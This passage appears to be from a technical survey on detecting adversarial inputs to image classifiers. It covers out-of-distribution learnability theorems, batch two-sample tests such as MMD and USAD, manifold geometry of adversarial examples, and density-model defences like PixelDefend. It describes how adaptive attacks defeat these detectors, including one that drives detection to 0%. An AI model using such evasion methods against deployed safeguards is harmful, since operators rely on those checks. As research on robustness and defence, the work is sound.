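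A defender can try to supply the missing numerator by collecting examples of other inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with photographs of cups and skyscrapers as a third class meaning "other". The network put bottles and cans in that class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The photographs in the "other" class served as the alternative, and the detector worked for inputs that resembled them.

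### A distribution that defeats any fixed detector

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any detector and any data distribution, there is some other distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector rejects, and let half of all inputs come from each source. The detector's error rate is

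$$\tfrac12\left[P_{\text{real}}(A) + 1 - P_{\text{other}}(A)\right] = \tfrac12\left[1 + P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{other}}(A)\right].$$

The detector beats a coin flip only if it rejects other inputs more often than real ones. If it accepts anything, some distribution of other inputs produces only inputs it accepts, so P_other(A) = 0 and the error rate is at least one half. If it rejects everything, both rejection probabilities are 1 and the error rate is exactly one half.

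The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because one distribution that satisfies it is the data distribution itself, which no detector could tell apart from real data. The theorem also lets the distribution depend on the detector. That seems too pessimistic for natural changes, such as a hospital's new scanner, because they aren't designed to fool a detector, but it fairly describes an attacker who has studied the detector. However, an attacker with a perturbation budget has less freedom than the theorem allows, because every input must lie within ε of a real example and also get the wrong label. A detector that rejects all such inputs would withstand this attacker, even though some other distribution would still defeat it. The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector, but not one for this narrower purpose.

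Seleznova and colleagues propose a different goal, which is to reject an input exactly when it lies outside the support of the data distribution. The ideal detector then no longer depends on the alternative. They argue that the model gives the same answer to an input whatever other sources exist, so other sources should not affect whether the model can be trusted on it. This is a reasonable view of what OOD detection is for, but in the bell-curve example the ideal detector would accept every number, even x = 50, because the support of N(0,1) is the whole real line. Where the support does have edges, the defender has to find them from a sample, with the difficulties already described.

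The change of goal makes a kind of one-sided proof possible without specifying an alternative. Take any continuous function that turns an input into a list of numbers, such as a network's features, and suppose that the features of all real examples lie in a flat subspace, like a plane in three-dimensional space. If an input's features lie outside that subspace, the input must be outside the support. Otherwise, real examples very similar to it would occur with positive probability, and by continuity their features would lie outside the subspace too. An input whose features lie in the subspace may be inside or outside the support. The proof also requires the subspace for the whole distribution, and one estimated from a sample can lack directions that only rare real examples use.

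### What a learner has to assume

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to a fixed detector. A learner that adapts to the data distribution might do better, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when it can. The learner must handle a collection of possible pairings, each of a data distribution with a distribution of other inputs. It receives only a sample of real examples and outputs a rule. OOD detection is *learnable* for the collection if, as the sample grows, the rule's expected error approaches that of the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every pairing.

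Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection, unlike ordinary classification, can't be learnable in this sense without assumptions about the distribution. If the collection contains every pairing, no learner succeeds, except in the trivial case where all the rules available to it accept and reject the same inputs.

Overlapping supports are enough to cause the failure. For the two bell curves, the threshold with the lowest overall error is

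$$1 + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If half of all inputs come from the other source, the defender should reject everything above 1. If only 1% do, the threshold rises to 3.3, because most inputs between 1 and 3.3 are then real. The learner cannot estimate π from a sample of real examples, so it cannot know where to put the threshold. Fang and colleagues use the same conflict in their general proof. A rule can avoid all errors on real examples by accepting everything, or all errors on other inputs by rejecting everything. They show that learning for every value of π requires rules that come arbitrarily close to avoiding both kinds of error at once, which is impossible where the supports overlap.

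AUROC does not depend on π, but they prove an impossibility theorem for it too. In the bell-curve example, the best AUROC is 0.921 against either N(2,1) or N(−2,1) alone, but the two cases need opposite rankings. The best AUROC against an even mixture of the two is 0.855. A learner trained only on draws from N(0,1) can't determine which ranking it needs.

Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, learning fails even when the supports are disjoint and a perfect rule exists, if the available rules have finite VC dimension. This means that there is a limit to how many points the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have such a limit. With fully connected networks, learning is possible for all disjoint pairings if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10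 image can take about 10^7398 different values. In the simplest version of the problem, with one class of real data, the available rules must also include nearly every possible way of dividing those values.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the restriction on the rules and finds that disjoint supports are still not enough. If half of all inputs come from outside the real distribution, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below 25%. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of real and outside distributions. A learner that accepts much beyond the sample therefore risks accepting outside inputs, and one that accepts little beyond it risks rejecting most real examples.

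They also prove several positive results, partly by relaxing the definition. Under *uniform* learnability, a number of examples that can be stated in advance achieves a given accuracy for every pairing in the collection. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the learner always stops eventually and reaches the given accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distributions and may be arbitrarily large. The table gives their results for disjoint supports.

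| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | yes | if the support of the real data also has a known maximum width |
| Real or other inputs have a density of known smoothness | yes | if the support of the real data also has a known maximum width |
| Support of the real data is convex (no dents or holes) | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
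| Support is convex and the real data have a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

The smoothness result is the most surprising, because it allows the supports to come arbitrarily close together. Suppose the density of real examples cannot change too quickly, in the sense that |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ. If y is an input that the other distribution can produce, then p(y) = 0, because the supports are disjoint. Rearranging gives

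$$\|x-y\| \ge \left(\frac{p(x)}{C}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

A point where real examples are dense must therefore be some distance from anything the other source can produce. The learner estimates the density of real examples, accepts the regions where it is high enough, and rejects the rest, where real examples are rare. If instead the density of the other inputs is smooth, they can't concentrate just outside the real support, so the learner only needs to accept small balls around the observed examples.

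Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that good properties of this kind may explain why OOD detectors often do well in practice despite the earlier impossibility theorems. That is plausible for benchmarks in which the other images come from a clearly different collection, but the assumptions fit adversarial inputs badly. When the supports are a distance τ apart, the learner is again a union of balls, with radius τ. If τ is as small as a typical perturbation budget, this learner faces the shortage of examples described earlier. If real images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space, they have no density in that space, so they can't have a smooth one. An attacker's inputs need not have a density either, since the attacker can send the same image repeatedly. The "test set attack" uses real examples, so its inputs lie inside the support of the real images.

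### What changes with a group of inputs

A defender who receives several inputs from the same source has a sample from the alternative, which a single input cannot provide. The defender can then use a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution and needs no description of the alternative in advance.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied such a test to adversarial inputs. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. With k(x, y) as a measure of similarity between two inputs, x and x′ drawn from one distribution, and y and y′ from the other, its square is

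$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The test statistic is the average similarity within each distribution minus the similarity between them, and it is zero if the distributions are identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much it varies when both sets are legitimate, so they could judge whether a measured value was too large to be chance. They set the false alarm rate at about 5% and called an attack confidently detected at a given set size if all 200 repetitions of the test flagged it.

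On MNIST, the test needed 50 inputs to detect the fast gradient sign method and 100 to detect an attack that changes about 20 pixels. Ten were enough for an attack that targets a linear classifier and makes much larger changes. An attack on decision trees that alters about one pixel went undetected even with 500 inputs. On Android malware and medical data, the test needed between 10 and 50 inputs. With smaller sets its statistical confidence fell, and Grosse and colleagues state that it cannot identify individual adversarial inputs. They tried the test and other simple outlier methods on single inputs, and found that many of these worked poorly on high-dimensional data. For single inputs, they instead trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, the kind of defence that Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack defeated. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that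 optimisation-based attacks can get around their approach.

Newer tests need fewer inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mostly picks up differences in averages, whereas adversarial inputs often differ from clean ones in how spread out their features are and in how much those features change when someone adds random noise to the input. Their method, USAD, measures both properties. For a batch of m inputs with features f₁ to f_m, the spread is

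$$\hat V = \frac1m \sum_i k(f_i,f_i) - \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k(f_i,f_j),$$

the average similarity of each input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs. USAD compares this with the spread of a reference set of clean examples, makes a similar comparison for the effect of noise, and combines the two results into one number. It then pools the batch with the reference set, reshuffles them at random many times, and recalculates the number each time. If the original value is higher than about 95% of the reshuffled ones, USAD flags the batch. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, provided that clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

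Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255 and a standard attack that repeats the fast gradient step many times. USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten adversarial inputs, whereas an earlier MMD-based detector flagged 29%. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's number low. USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. This is much better than the single-input detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, but Zhou and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack. When adaptive attacks targeted the two measurements separately, the detection rates with ten inputs fell to 19% for spread and 39% for noise. The combination may hold up better because suppressing both signals at once is hard, or because the attack on it was weaker than it could have been.

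These figures are for batches that contain only adversarial inputs. In batches of 50 under the standard attack, USAD flagged 90% of batches when 20 of the inputs were adversarial, but only 35% when ten were. In the bell-curve example, if two of ten draws come from N(2,1) and the rest from N(0,1), the expected mean is 0.4 instead of 2. With the best threshold on the mean, the false-alarm and miss rates then sum to 0.53, which is worse than when testing a single draw known to come from one distribution or the other. An attacker who can spread attacks thinly through ordinary traffic can therefore easily avoid notice.

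A flagged batch may also contain no attack. USAD tests whether two distributions are equal, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the incoming images can trigger it. Even when a batch is flagged, every input in it may be unremarkable by itself. For example, a single draw of 1 from N(0,1) is ordinary, but ten draws that all fall between 0.9 and 1.1 would be extremely unlikely.

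The formula for the spread compares different members of the batch, so with a batch of one it has no pairs to compare and divides by zero. A defender could still reshuffle a single input with the reference set by using another score. This would mean checking whether the input's score is among the highest 5%, and the defender would again have to choose the score without knowing the alternative. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor to use alongside single-input detectors. They suggest ranking the members of a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the result, but their guarantees apply only to the batch as a whole.

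## Do adversarial inputs really lie outside the data distribution?

A perfect membership test would accept every input in the support of the data distribution and reject all others. It would catch every adversarial input only if they all lay outside the support. Most images that standard attacks produce probably do lie outside it. But models also make mistakes on real examples, and in high dimensions these mistakes can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every other real example.

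### Leaving the surface

Many researchers explain adversarial inputs in terms of the *manifold*, the low-dimensional surface on which real images seem to lie. On this view, an attack pushes an image off the manifold into a region that training did not cover. Several defences are based on this idea, including PixelDefend, which reported that adversarial images have low probability under a density model.

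Adversarial inputs plausibly lie off the surface that real images occupy, because that surface has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, lie on a surface with 26 dimensions, a small step in a random direction has on average only 26/3,072 of its squared length along the surface, or less than 1%. An attacker doesn't choose directions at random, but the model can more easily go wrong off the surface, because the training images never vary in those directions and so training doesn't correct the model's errors there. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. A larger gap between the dimension of the space and that of the data leaves accuracy on real examples unchanged but makes the network easier to fool with steps off the surface.

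Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest that this weakness arises during training, when the boundary between two classes quickly moves close to the image surface, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Because the boundary stays so close to the surface, a tiny step off it is enough to cross the boundary. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like random noise and not like the class the model assigns.

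The most direct evidence comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset whose surface is known by randomly shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They then attacked a classifier and, for each adversarial image, looked for the closest image that the same process could have produced. This was almost always the original. If the attack had moved the image partly along the surface, some other point on the surface would have been closer, so the attack must have moved the image off the surface almost at a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface by a flat patch through the 50 nearest neighbours.

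In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space off the surface a network assigns to its classes. They started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. They calculated the participation ratio of the resulting images, which is roughly the number of directions in which a set of images varies substantially. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Among 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the images that matched a string of gibberish varied in as many directions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

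Each search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident enough, so these numbers show that the confident regions pass close to almost any static image, but not necessarily that they fill the space. Even so, a standard network is confident about a vast number of inputs that the data distribution would never produce. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related effect inside CLIP, with adversarial images varying more than clean ones in directions where clean images vary little.

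Random noise also moves inputs off the surface, usually without changing the model's answer, so being off the surface doesn't show that an input is an attack. In the earlier number-line example, a perfect membership test would reject both the adversarial input 1.3 and the harmless input 1.1.

Whether an input lies outside the support also depends on what counts as real data. Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial images have exactly zero probability, which is convincing for handwritten characters whose background pixels are always black. But photographs contain sensor noise. If that noise can take any value, however rarely, the support fills the whole pixel space and no image lies outside it. Adversarial images could then only be improbable, and a defender would need to know how improbable an input must be to justify rejecting it.

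### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the manifold account on artificial data whose support they knew exactly. Each real example lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and is labelled by its sphere. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer sphere has radius 1.3. Half the examples lie on each sphere, spread evenly over its surface.

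They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that can only produce real examples. The attack takes a small step that increases the model's loss, rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, and repeats. Every point it produces is therefore on the same sphere as the starting point and has the same true label and probability density.

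The attack still found errors. The nearest error it could find was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A perfect membership test would accept all of these errors, and so would a perfect density model, because the density is the same everywhere on the sphere.

A simpler network helps to explain how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid,

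$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the directions whose coefficients are wrong in the same way, and then they no longer cancel.

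Gilmer and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to any model. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the model gets wrong. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds with probability μ. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.104.

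The proof uses the arrangement that puts the errors as far as possible from everything else, which is a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way up from the centre to the pole, so most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap with 1% of the surface then starts just 0.104 above the equator, and any other arrangement of the same total size is even closer, on average, to a random point.

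Reducing the error rate increases the average distance to the nearest error only slowly. The error rate has to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000 to double that distance from 0.104 to 0.208. Gilmer and colleagues trained three kinds of network with varying amounts of data and found that all of them came close to the theoretical limit while their error rates were still large enough to measure. They conclude that, for this dataset, the only way to move errors much farther away is to greatly reduce the error rate.

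They were less sure about real images, with good reason. For MNIST, they constructed a set that contains about 1% of the digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. So the geometry of MNIST doesn't force a model with that error rate to have errors so close.

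### What happens in a cube of pixels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which form an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has U = 10. Suppose the model assigns a label to every input and gives this class at most half of the cube's volume. Then at least a share

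$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

of the class's examples are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an input with a different label. (The original theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, identify as a typo.)

The part of the cube that the model does not assign to the class has at least half the volume. In high dimensions, nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance of any region that large. The safe examples must lie in the small volume that remains, and because the class's density never exceeds U, only a small share of its examples can fit there.

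For ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, with ε = 1, the formula gives

$$1 - 10 \times \frac{e^{-\pi}}{2\pi} \approx 0.93.$$

Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 grey levels out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1. So under these conditions, any model would be vulnerable to small changes on at least 93% of the examples in such a class.

Even a model that always gives the right answer can have adversarial inputs, but only under the definition that takes an input's label from the original image. The ten classes together fill the cube, so moving an image into another class's region turns it into a real example of that class, and a perfect model correctly gives it the new label. A membership test would also be correct to accept it.

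But the conditions are very demanding. With ε = 1, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 145. Even a class spread evenly over 99% of the range of each pixel value fills only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its U is about 3 × 10¹³. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, they have no finite density in it. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise and applying the theorem to the result.

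Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the condition on three collections of photographs and AI-generated images, each at several resolutions. They calculated the volume of the smallest box they could draw around each class, with its sides lined up with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the sides averaged about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 × 96. These are rough estimates, because the study had only 300 original photographs per class and made the rest by flipping, cropping and filtering them, but the margin is large. Even at the lower resolution, the theorem would be informative only for changes of at least about half the full range of every pixel value, whereas successful attacks typically changed values by 1% of that range or less.

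The theorem therefore seems not to apply to real images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that it cannot apply if a robust classifier exists, because such a classifier requires at least one class to have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They also prove that a robust classifier does exist if every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart. The gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured are consistent with this separation.

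But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. The mean squared change needed to fool a CLIP-based classifier on 90% of the seed photographs was one-tenth as large at 400 × 400 pixels as at 64 × 64. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

The theorem also requires the model to label every input, which matters for detectors. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a model with a "don't know" answer can escape the bound, since it could label only a tiny part of the cube. An attacker could still make the model useless for some images by pushing them into the "don't know" region, but could less easily make it confidently wrong.

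### Errors among real images

Spheres and cubes are poor models of photographs, so it is worth looking for in-distribution errors in images directly. Nobody knows the support of the distribution of real photographs, so Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, made their own images with computer graphics. They took 3D models of objects in 11 categories, chose camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges, and rendered about half a million training images. Any image rendered with settings in these ranges is a real example by construction, and its true label is the object's category.

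They started from an image that a network classified correctly and searched nearby camera settings for one that produced an error. The search tries many small variations, keeps the most promising and varies those again, always staying within the ranges used for training. On ResNet18, a standard network, the search found an error for 71% of the images, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing the lighting worked for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Across seven networks, the success rates ranged from 45% to 86% for the camera and from 25% to 65% for lighting.

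This is good evidence that real examples can be adversarial, but weaker evidence that the same is true for very accurate models. The seven networks classified only 58% to 82% of ordinary test images correctly, so errors were already common. A small camera movement can also change many pixels by a lot, so these images may lie well outside an ε-ball around the original.

In a simpler experiment without images, Madan and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points from two separate boxes. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but starting from nearly every correctly classified point, the search could still find a misclassified point inside the boxes. More data fixed this in 20 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the fix took almost 100 times as many points, and in 500 dimensions, even ten million points were not enough.

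Stutz and colleagues, whose experiment with letters showed ordinary attacks leaving the surface, also looked for errors on the surface. They varied the settings that generate an image, such as its rotation or scale, instead of its pixels. These settings are unknown for handwritten characters and clothing, so they trained a separate image generator for each class to keep the true label from changing. They then varied the generator's inputs. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

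These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images and usually involved larger pixel changes. With more training data, the test error fell and so did the success rate of attacks along the surface, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-surface adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search. The evidence is strongest for the letters, because the trained generators used for the other images sometimes produced results that were not quite realistic.

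### From r to r/2

If most adversarial images lie off the surface, a defender who knew the surface could try to undo the attack by moving each input back to it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves how much this would achieve. The paper defines the *in-distribution robustness* of a real example x as the distance from x to the nearest real example that the model labels differently. The *unconstrained robustness* is the distance from x to the nearest input of any kind that the model labels differently, so it is never larger than the in-distribution robustness.

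Their modified model replaces each input with the nearest real example and gives the original model's label for that. If the original model has in-distribution robustness r at x, the modified one has unconstrained robustness of at least r/2. To see why, suppose an attacker moves x to x′, less than r/2 away, and let x* be the real example nearest to x′. Since x is itself a real example, x* can't be farther from x′ than x is. Therefore

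$$d(x, x^*) \le d(x, x') + d(x', x^*) < \frac r2 + \frac r2 = r,$$

and the original model gives x* the same label as x. On the number line, the input 1.3 would go back to 1.0 and get the label A.

The theorem assumes that the defender knows every possible real example and can find the one nearest to a given input. Fawzi and colleagues represent the real examples as all the images a generator can produce. This result doesn't require the generator to be smooth, although their separate upper limits on robustness do. An approximate generator would break the guarantee, because the nearest image it can produce might not be a real example, or might not be the nearest real example.

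With a perfect membership test, the defender could reject x′ unless it is a real example. This defence works against every perturbation smaller than r, because any perturbed input that passes the test still gets the original label. Relabelling works only up to half that distance, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's comparison of detectors and classifiers.

How much this would help in practice depends on r. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10 and measured both kinds of robustness on its images. For a quarter of them, a change of 0.023% of an image's typical length was enough to alter the answer of one standard network. If the altered image also had to be one that the generator could produce, the figure was 0.48%, about 20 times larger. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 0.20% and 0.83%. Off-surface inputs therefore account for much of the weakness, but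 even the larger changes are very small. (Some of them may have correctly changed the label, since the measurement counted any change in the model's answer.)

### What a perfect membership test would miss

A perfect membership test would accept every real example that the model gets wrong, so it could not stop the "test set attack" described earlier. It would also accept a spammer's newly composed image, because it is an ordinary example of spam.

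Even if a network has a low error rate, an attacker who must start from a given example may still be able to reach a real example that the network gets wrong. In the spheres experiment, the distances to the nearest error were tightly clustered around the average of 0.18. An attacker allowed to move a point by up to 0.2 could therefore reach such an error from most points on the inner sphere, although the network made no errors on 20 million random points. Nobody can yet measure the share of photographs for which this is possible, because that would require knowing which altered images are real examples.

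## Can a density model recognise an adversarial input?

Nobody has a perfect membership test, but a defender can train a density model on the sample and reject every input to which the model assigns a low density. If adversarial images mostly lie where real ones are rare or absent, this detector should catch most of them. In one test, it caught nearly all the images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but none from an attack that was.

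### How models assign a density

An *autoregressive* model breaks the problem into many small predictions. PixelCNN, a well-known example, goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

For a CIFAR-10 image this is a product of 3,072 numbers, so researchers usually report *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072. Fewer bits mean a more probable image. Even a difference of one bit per dimension is a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10^925, in probability.

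A *normalizing flow* learns an invertible function f that turns real examples into draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard bell curve in every coordinate. The density of x is then the density of f(x) under the simple distribution, multiplied by the factor by which f stretches the space around x:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Suppose real examples are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Halving them gives N(0,1), so their density at x is half the density of N(0,1) at x/2. For images, flows such as RealNVP and Glow build f from many simple layers. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged, then rescales and shifts the other half by amounts that a neural network computes from the unchanged half. This keeps f invertible and makes the stretching factor easy to calculate.

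Diffusion models don't give a density directly. They learn a denoiser D, which takes an image with added noise of standard deviation σ and estimates the clean image. The best possible denoiser satisfies

$$D_\sigma(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where p_σ is the density of noisy images. The correction therefore points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. If real examples follow N(0,1) and the noise also has standard deviation 1, the noisy numbers have variance 2, the slope of their log density at x is −x/2, and the best guess at the clean number is x/2. The model thus learns the slope of the log density but not its height. Detectors based on diffusion models usually rely on a substitute, such as how well the model removes noise from an input, or the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the log density.

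A defender can turn any of these numbers into a detector by picking a threshold, such as the value that 1% of real examples fall below.

### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean images and used it to test one input at a time. If T of the N training images have a density no higher than the input's, the input's p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

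With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a detector with a 1% threshold rejects an input if fewer than 500 of them have a density as low as the input's. This keeps the false alarm rate at 1% as long as the model assigns similar densities to new clean images and training images. If the model had memorised its training images, it would assign them densities that were too high, and the detector would reject too many new images. But Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected when the model has not memorised its training images.

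They then attacked a network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The PixelCNN was trained without any information about the network or the attacks, yet it gave the attacked images systematically lower densities. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version were easy to detect. Two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the network lowered the density less, but still clearly.

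Random noise of the same size also lowered the density, even though the network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. Noise that shifts each value by a random whole number between −8 and 8 has 17 equally likely outcomes, so describing it takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits per value. No density model can average fewer bits than that on such images (ignoring values that the noise would push past pure black or white), whereas a good PixelCNN needs only about 3 bits per value for clean ones. The detector therefore responds to unpredictable detail, whether or not it fools the classifier.

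Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair inputs, a process they call purification. Ideally, the defence would find the most probable image within a set distance of the input and classify that instead. An exact search is infeasible, so PixelDefend goes through the colour values one by one and replaces each with the most probable value at most 16 levels away. Later defences purify with diffusion models. An adaptive version of PixelDefend leaves an image unchanged if its density is high enough, although Song and colleagues set that threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation budget of 8 levels. The last column shows accuracy against whichever of their attacks lowered it most.

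| Defence | Clean images | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on a repeated gradient attack | 87% | 32% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% |
| Adversarial training on a single-step attack, with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% |

These attacks targeted the classifier without the purification step. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished during the long purification process, and none of the 100 images produced in ten hours of computing fooled it. They argued that because the classifier and the PixelCNN were trained separately, a change that misleads the classifier should seldom also give the image a high density under the PixelCNN. But they noted in their conclusion that the PixelCNN is sensitive "only in one direction": it easily detects changes that lower the density, but not changes that raise it.

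### An attack that takes density into account

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the detection experiment with a PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. They set the threshold at 4.68 bits, which gave a false alarm rate of 1% and caught 99.7% of the images from a standard attack with the same budget of 8 levels. They then changed the attack to optimise for both a wrong label and a high density. With the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the new adversarial images, which had a higher density than the clean images they came from.

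An adversarial input therefore doesn't need to have a low density, at least under this model. The low density in the earlier tests came from attacks that weren't designed to avoid it, and so left the same kind of unpredictable detail as random noise. The threshold was also loose. The gap between 3.02 and 4.68 bits amounts to about 5,100 bits over a whole image, so the detector accepted images up to about 2^5100 times less probable than an average one. The threshold had to be this loose because real photographs differ so much in how predictable they are. PixelDefend's purification relies on almost any input having more probable images close to it, and an attacker can use those images too.

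The experiment doesn't show whether the true density of these images is high. The PixelCNN may be wrong about them, and a better model might give them a low density. But this is little help to a defender, who has only the model to judge by. An attacker can search for inputs that both the model and the classifier get wrong.

Purification did little better. Uesato and colleagues' version of PixelDefend was 75% accurate against the strongest attack they took from the original evaluation. A gradient-free attack on the whole system reduced this to 10%. They acknowledge that their implementation differed from the original, so the exact figures might differ too. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, was 47% accurate against a gradient attack and 51% accurate against the gradient-free one. They conclude that purification had mostly made adversarial inputs harder to find, without removing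 them.

### Unrelated images with a higher density

High density does not show that an image is real, so raising an attack image's density need not make it more like a real one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. CIFAR-10 test images took 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers took 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher probability. Over a whole image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model treated a typical house number as roughly 10^994 times as probable as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

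PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, behaved the same way, so the problem isn't specific to Glow. It also appeared in models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and in Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. But it didn't appear in reverse, since a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

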